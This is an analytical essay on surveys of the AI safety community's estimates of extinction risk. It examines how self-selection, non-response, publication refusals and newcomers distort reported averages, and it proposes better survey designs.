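Two people can give the same overall estimate in a survey while disagreeing enormously about how dangerous the race to build superintelligence is. Raemon therefore recommends estimating the risk of building superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, separately from the overall risk. One commenter objected that developers will use different techniques by the time they build it, so the first estimate could greatly overstate the danger, and that people would quote it as the overall risk.

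Yudkowsky suggests asking people for the minimum policy that would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Readers found this hard to answer. They asked whose policy he meant, and how low the remaining risk had to be for extinction to count as prevented. One compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for 50 years. Answers would reveal disagreements like the one Tegmark described, but they would be hard to compare from year to year.

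Other readers defended numbers. One thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of an AI takeover without ever giving an estimate, and that the main problem was that "doom" covers several events with different probabilities. *Stop talking about p(doom)* had made a similar complaint in January 2024, noting that some people also use the term for risks from nuclear war and climate change. A precisely worded question would fix that. Another commenter valued numbers because they let people check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. A third replied that two people who give each other the same number may wrongly conclude that they agree, when before they at least knew that they didn't know whether they agreed.

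The number may also help push people apart. A commenter on Raemon's post complained that people with high estimates often recommend ignoring anyone whose estimate is too low, and vice versa. *In partial defence of p(doom)* comes close to recommending such sorting. If an employee of a leading AI company gave an estimate below 1 percent, its author would take that as a sign that the person probably didn't know the arguments or was "maybe dumb in some ways", but would sometimes still talk to them to explain the situation. If the employee answered 80 percent, the author would discuss what a person in that job should do.

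## How self-selection shapes the numbers

To be counted in a survey of the AI safety community, a person has to enter the field, stay in it, receive an invitation and reply. Some organisers also need the person's permission to publish their estimate. People with high and low estimates may drop out at different rates at each stage, so a published average can be far from the average among everyone who has thought about the question.

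### Who is left at each stage

Self-selection probably raises the average estimate more when people decide whether to enter AI safety than at any later stage. People who think AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe have little reason to spend a career preventing one. According to Astral Codex Ten, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 550 people with some claim to expertise in AI between 2012 and 2014. Those in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 percent, while those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7 percent. The gap doesn't show whether worried people chose the speculative fields or became worried after joining them.

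Nobody appears to have collected estimates from people as they left the field. People who decide the danger is small have a reason to find other work, which would raise the average among those who stay, but people who decide catastrophe is almost certain may also give up, which would lower it. The Future of Humanity Institute has closed since Bensinger surveyed it in May 2021. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* reports that the former OpenAI employees he wrote to included people from what would become Anthropic. A survey sent to the same organisations today would reach a rather different set of people.

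Organisers then decide whom to invite, and they mostly know of people through their work on the risk, so this stage probably raises the average again. The choice of whom to include can be fairly arbitrary. Bensinger originally meant to survey only technical researchers at five organisations, but added Open Philanthropy and people working on strategy at a colleague's suggestion. The guest list of the 2026 summit caused an open dispute, and surveys of machine-learning researchers attract similar complaints. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Including them might well have lowered the estimates, since many AI ethicists consider talk of extinction a distraction.

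AI Impacts' surveys also provide the best evidence about who replies. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in 2023 and declined to answer because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Mitchell didn't reply because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that junior researchers and people keen to be heard are the most likely to answer. By contrast, a handful of people wrote to AI Impacts to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited.

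These stories suggest that non-response inflates the estimates, but they don't show by how much. In 2024 AI Impacts provided a link where people who declined to take part could explain why. Only 12 used it, out of tens of thousands of people. Two said they wanted to avoid consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down or less attention to systemic problems. About 15 percent of the people who opened the 2023 questionnaire left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, so many probably left before reaching it.

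Surveys of the concerned community are less likely to provoke a boycott by sceptics, but their subject is also less well hidden. AI Impacts' invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", whereas Bensinger's respondents could see the title "Existential risk from AI". He noticed that people with high estimates left many more substantive comments than others. If they put more effort into the form, they may also have been more willing to fill it in. On the other hand, his survey had only two main questions, which he thought might have attracted busier or less interested people than Clarke's much longer survey.

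The last stage, publication, may have the opposite effect. Five people, three of them self-described experts, refused to let Bates publish their answers to the 2022 survey. The experts were the more worried group, so the refusals probably lowered the published average a little, but those five answers aren't public.

In the comments on *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger lists several further reasons to expect the most worried people not to publish estimates under their own names. A person with a high estimate may fear causing a panic that makes companies race or governments regulate badly. People who are optimistic about AI also tend to be optimistic about public debate, so they have more reason to join it. If the first few people to publish happen to be optimists, they may encourage other optimists and discourage pessimists. But another forum user pointed out that the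 main audience for these estimates is people who already care about existential risk and may find a high number reassuring because it confirms that their work matters.

### How unequal response changes a percentage

The effect of unequal response rates is simple to calculate. Divide the invited people into the highly concerned and everyone else. Then

reported odds = true odds × (response rate of the highly concerned ÷ response rate of everyone else).

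Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 people to take a survey, and 250 of them, or 25 percent, are highly concerned. If 40 percent of the highly concerned people and 20 percent of the others respond, the organiser receives 100 replies from the first group and 150 from the second, so 40 percent of respondents are highly concerned. The formula gives the same result, since multiplying the true odds of 1 to 3 by the response-rate ratio of 2 gives odds of 2 to 3, or 40 percent.

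If the organiser repeats the survey a few years later and 30 percent of each group answers, the reported share falls to 25 percent. Concern appears to have dropped by 15 percentage points, although nobody has changed their mind. The organiser can't detect the problem from the overall response rate, because it has risen from 25 to 30 percent.

Two readers argued about the likely size of the ratio when AI Impacts announced its 2023 results on the EA Forum. On one question, roughly 40 percent of respondents had put at least a 10 percent chance on extinction or something similarly bad. One reader thought a 15 percent response rate on such a loaded subject made the result nearly useless. The other asked how large the bias would have to be to matter. The table shows what the true share would be at several ratios.

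| How much likelier concerned people were to answer | True share if the survey reports 40% |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 50% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 31% |
| Twice as likely | 25% |
| 3 times as likely | 18% |

The second reader thought a ratio of 3, or even 2, was implausible. The largest differences in response rates between demographic groups, such as academics and industry researchers, were about 1.5 to 1. If people's opinion on a topic could double their response rate even when they weren't told the survey was about it, dozens of other traits should have large effects too, and so many large effects could hardly coexist.

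That argument is good for a survey with a vague invitation but weaker for one whose title mentions existential risk. MIRI staff in 2021 are the only group inside the concerned community for which the ratio can be calculated. Bensinger invited 117 people, including 17 MIRI staff, and 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. That is 5 of the 17 MIRI staff invited, compared with 22 of the other 100 people, so MIRI staff were apparently about 1.3 times as likely as others to reply and name their employer. With one fewer MIRI respondent, the ratio would have been close to 1.

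AI Impacts has also looked for signs of bias in its own surveys. In 2022 Katja Grace sent some invitations with no logo and others with different logos, including those of MIRI, Oxford and AI Impacts. In each case, between 8 and 9 percent of people replied before reminders roughly doubled the rate. She warns that this wasn't a careful experiment. Even a careful comparison of response rates could miss bias, because a MIRI logo could attract worried people and repel the same number of sceptics, leaving the rate unchanged. For the 2016 survey, the team compared respondents with a random subset of non-respondents. Grace (2023) says their demographics weren't very different, but people of the same age, sex and employer can still disagree completely about AI.

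Some of the measured differences in response rates would even have lowered the estimates. In 2023, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84 percent as likely as average to respond, and those who responded gave higher median estimates of risk.

### Worst cases for the 2021 survey

Without any assumption about who replies, all that remains is a range. In May 2021, 44 of about 117 people answered Bensinger's survey, and 73 did not. The median for misalignment was 30 percent. Suppose exactly half of the respondents, 22 people, gave 30 percent or more. If every one of the 73 others would have answered less than 30 percent, the share of invited people at or above that level was

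22/117 ≈ 19 percent.

If all 73 would have answered 30 percent or more, it was

(22 + 73)/117 = 95/117 ≈ 81 percent.

More than half of the 117 people invited didn't answer, so the median for the whole group could have been anything from 0 to 100 percent. The 44 answers averaged 40 percent, so the mean for the whole group could have been anything from 15 percent, if the others would all have said zero, to 77 percent, if they would all have said 100.

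These extremes are very unlikely. If people whose estimates were 30 percent or above were between half and twice as likely to answer as the rest, their share lies between 33 and 67 percent. But that narrower range depends on a guess about relative response rates, and most people who quote the survey don't realise they are making such a guess.

In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, 91 percent of respondents, or about 40 of the 44, gave misalignment a probability of 10 percent or more. Those 40 were 34 percent of everyone on Bensinger's list, so even if nobody else on it agreed with them, non-response can't explain away the finding that many people in these jobs thought the risk was at least one in ten. It could easily explain the difference between a median of 20 percent and a median of 30 percent, though.

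Response rates in this field are mostly too low to narrow the range of possible results much. The sceptical reader on the EA Forum noted that the medical journal *JAMA* asks for survey response rates above 60 percent, and the *BMJ* above 65. Clarke's survey, at 56 percent, would miss both standards, as would Bensinger's and the Rethink Priorities survey of governance researchers. The Meta Coordination Forum survey would easily meet both, with 41 replies from 45 people. If its organisers had asked about catastrophe and 21 of the 41 had answered 30 percent or more, the share of all 45 who held that view would have been between 47 and 56 percent.

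The machine-learning surveys have the same weakness on a larger scale. About 95 percent of the people who answered at least one question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey finished it. Grace calculates that the median would still have been 5 percent if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried. That calculation leaves out the roughly 17,000 people who never started the survey. If half of the 2,778 respondents gave 5 percent or more, the share of all 20,000 invitees who would have done so could be anywhere from 7 to 93 percent.

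### When newcomers change the average

Even if everyone answers, a growing field can produce a misleading trend. Suppose 100 people work in it and their average estimate is 30 percent. Over the next few years all of them become more worried, and their average rises to 35 percent. Meanwhile 200 newcomers join, with an average of 12 percent. The new mean is

(100 × 35 + 200 × 12)/300 ≈ 20 percent.

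The mean has fallen by about 10 points, even though every veteran's estimate went up. The veterans' new estimates raised the mean by just under 2 points, but the newcomers lowered it by 12. Someone who saw only the two averages would conclude that experience with better models had reassured people in the field.

Very worried newcomers would have the opposite effect, and it isn't obvious which kind of newcomer the real field has attracted. Before 2021, a person needed strong convictions to choose a career that many colleagues considered eccentric. The career became a more ordinary choice after the release of ChatGPT, so people with moderate estimates may have found it easier to join. But the release may also have drawn in people who were frightened by it. The average estimate in the LessWrong census hardly moved even though many of the respondents changed from year to year, but the census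 surveys a website's readers rather than members of a profession.

A survey organiser can partly solve this problem by asking when respondents entered the field and publishing a separate average for each group. In the example, the two averages of 35 and 12 percent would have made the cause of the fall obvious. Showing that the veterans had raised their average estimate from 30 percent would still require an earlier survey of the same people, because veterans with low estimates might have left the field.

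### Whether selection discredits the estimates

When the results of the 2026 summit appeared, titotal commented that "AI safety leaders" are selected for high concern, so their average is skewed upwards compared with that of experts in general. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* similarly argued that although most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, it would be absurd to cite them as evidence that most philosophers do.

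Both are right that the summit's median of 25 percent doesn't represent the view of AI experts in general, and nobody should quote it as if it did. It can still describe the people who answered, and titotal thought the results worth publishing. It is harder to tell whether a high average among people who chose this work is evidence about the danger itself.

One answer to the self-selection objection is that people may have entered the field because the evidence of risk persuaded them. Seismologists' warnings are taken seriously even though people who worry about earthquakes are more likely to study them. AI Impacts' data lend this answer a little support, since researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher risk estimates than those who hadn't.

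A survey of people who joined the field can't show whether the arguments for AI catastrophe are good. Suppose 1,000 people study those arguments carefully, and only those who end up putting the risk above 20 percent make it their career. Perhaps 100 would join if the case were weak and 800 if it were strong, but the average estimate inside the field could be the same either way. The share who were persuaded would help distinguish the two cases, but nobody has counted the people who studied the arguments and weren't convinced. The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting exercise were such people, but the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so their number doesn't show how common such sceptics are.

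People who know the subject well can still disagree about the risk. Field contrasts two prominent AI researchers: Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. It would help to know what people believed before they studied the arguments. The analogy with philosophers of religion would be a good one if most safety researchers had already been just as worried, but their worry would count for more if most had started out doubtful.

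Other groups select their members too, so none of them provides a neutral estimate. In the discussion of the 2022 forecasting tournament, one commenter suggested that only people who put the risk above 1 percent become safety researchers, and that forecasters who reach the same conclusion may leave general forecasting to join them. That would lower the average among the remaining forecasters. The tournament's two groups also differed in their social ties, as 42 percent of the domain experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

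Another participant in that discussion thought safety workers had a "giant financial and status incentive" to exaggerate. Others replied that AI developers have an equally good reason to play down the danger, and that safety workers have the skills to find other jobs easily. Incentives probably affect what people say, but they can be used to explain either a high or a low estimate after the fact, so they don't show how far to correct it.

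Another defence of the estimates, made by the reader who defended AI Impacts' survey, is that non-response distorts their level more than it distorts changes in a community's views over time. The formula partly supports this. If concerned people are always twice as likely to answer, the reported odds are always double the true odds. A true rise from 25 to 35 percent then appears as a rise from 40 to 52 percent, which is in the right direction and nearly the right size.

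This works only if the ratio stays the same, and it might not for many reasons. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey and later regretted it because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. If people like him stop replying, the estimates will rise. AI Impacts also widened its list from two publication venues to six between 2022 and 2023, and its response rate later fell to 10 percent. Even so, AI Impacts has kept its questions and methods far more consistent than anyone in the concerned community, where nearly every survey has had a new organiser, list and set of questions.

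Even if the threshold for joining the field stays the same, the average estimate inside it can fall while everyone becomes more worried. Suppose five people put the risk at 6, 8, 12, 20 and 40 percent, and only those at 10 percent or above join. The three members average 24 percent. If alarming news then raises all five estimates by 5 points, to 11, 13, 17, 25 and 45 percent, all five join and the average inside the field falls to about 22 percent. Something like this may have happened after ChatGPT, if it drew in people who had previously thought the risk a little too small to work on.

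Selection limits what anyone can conclude from the estimates, but it doesn't make them meaningless. A difference of 5 or 10 points between two surveys of different people could have come from any of these stages. A change in the same people's answers is much harder to attribute to selection.

### Designs that would help

The most direct way to measure changes of mind would be to survey a fixed panel repeatedly, including members who leave the field. If everyone who stops worrying drops out, the panel will appear to become more worried. The panel would also become less representative as newcomers arrive, so the organiser would need to survey a fresh sample each year and report it separately. The fresh samples would also help detect whether panel members were repeating their old answers to seem consistent.

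Bensinger could only estimate how many people his survey had reached. If organisations gave an outside body a list of everyone in safety and governance roles to invite, the survey's organisers could calculate a response rate for each employer and weight each employer properly. The outside body could hold the names itself, since respondents from groups as small as MIRI's might otherwise be easy to identify. Independent researchers would still need a separate list.

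Following up even a few non-respondents would have improved the 2021 survey a great deal. Suppose Bensinger had picked 20 of the 73 at random and pursued them until they all answered, and their average for misalignment was 20 percent. The estimate for everyone he invited would be

(44 × 40 + 73 × 20)/117 ≈ 28 percent,

instead of the 40 percent from respondents alone. With answers as spread out as those in his survey probably were, the typical error would be about 4 points. Without the follow-up, the possible range runs from 15 to 77 percent.

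Survey organisers could at least compare early replies with late ones to check for self-selection. Reminders roughly doubled the response to AI Impacts' 2022 survey, so about half of its respondents needed prompting. If those respondents were less worried than the ones who answered without a reminder, the people who never answered were probably less worried still.

Higher payments are a less certain remedy. The sceptical reader on the EA Forum proposed that AI Impacts offer $100 each to 4,000 randomly chosen researchers. If 30 percent had replied, this would have cost $120,000, less than the reader's estimate of roughly $138,000 for the 2023 payments. But AI Impacts had already tried offering $100, and if anything fewer people replied. Grace suggests paying some randomly chosen people much more than the usual $50 and estimating the effect. If the better-paid group replied more often and gave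 the same answers, that would be good evidence that the people who don't usually reply aren't very different from those who do.

Another commenter wished a big conference would add a couple of questions to its application form. Nearly everyone would answer, and at an effective altruism event that would include applicants the organisers later rejected, so the answers would show whether people more worried about AI are more likely to be admitted. But applicants might change their answers to improve their chances, unless the organisers promised not to look at them until they had decided whom to admit.

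None of this would show what happens when people enter the field. To find out, someone would have to survey students at the start of introductory AI safety courses, before they had heard most of the arguments, and again several years later, including those who had gone into other work.
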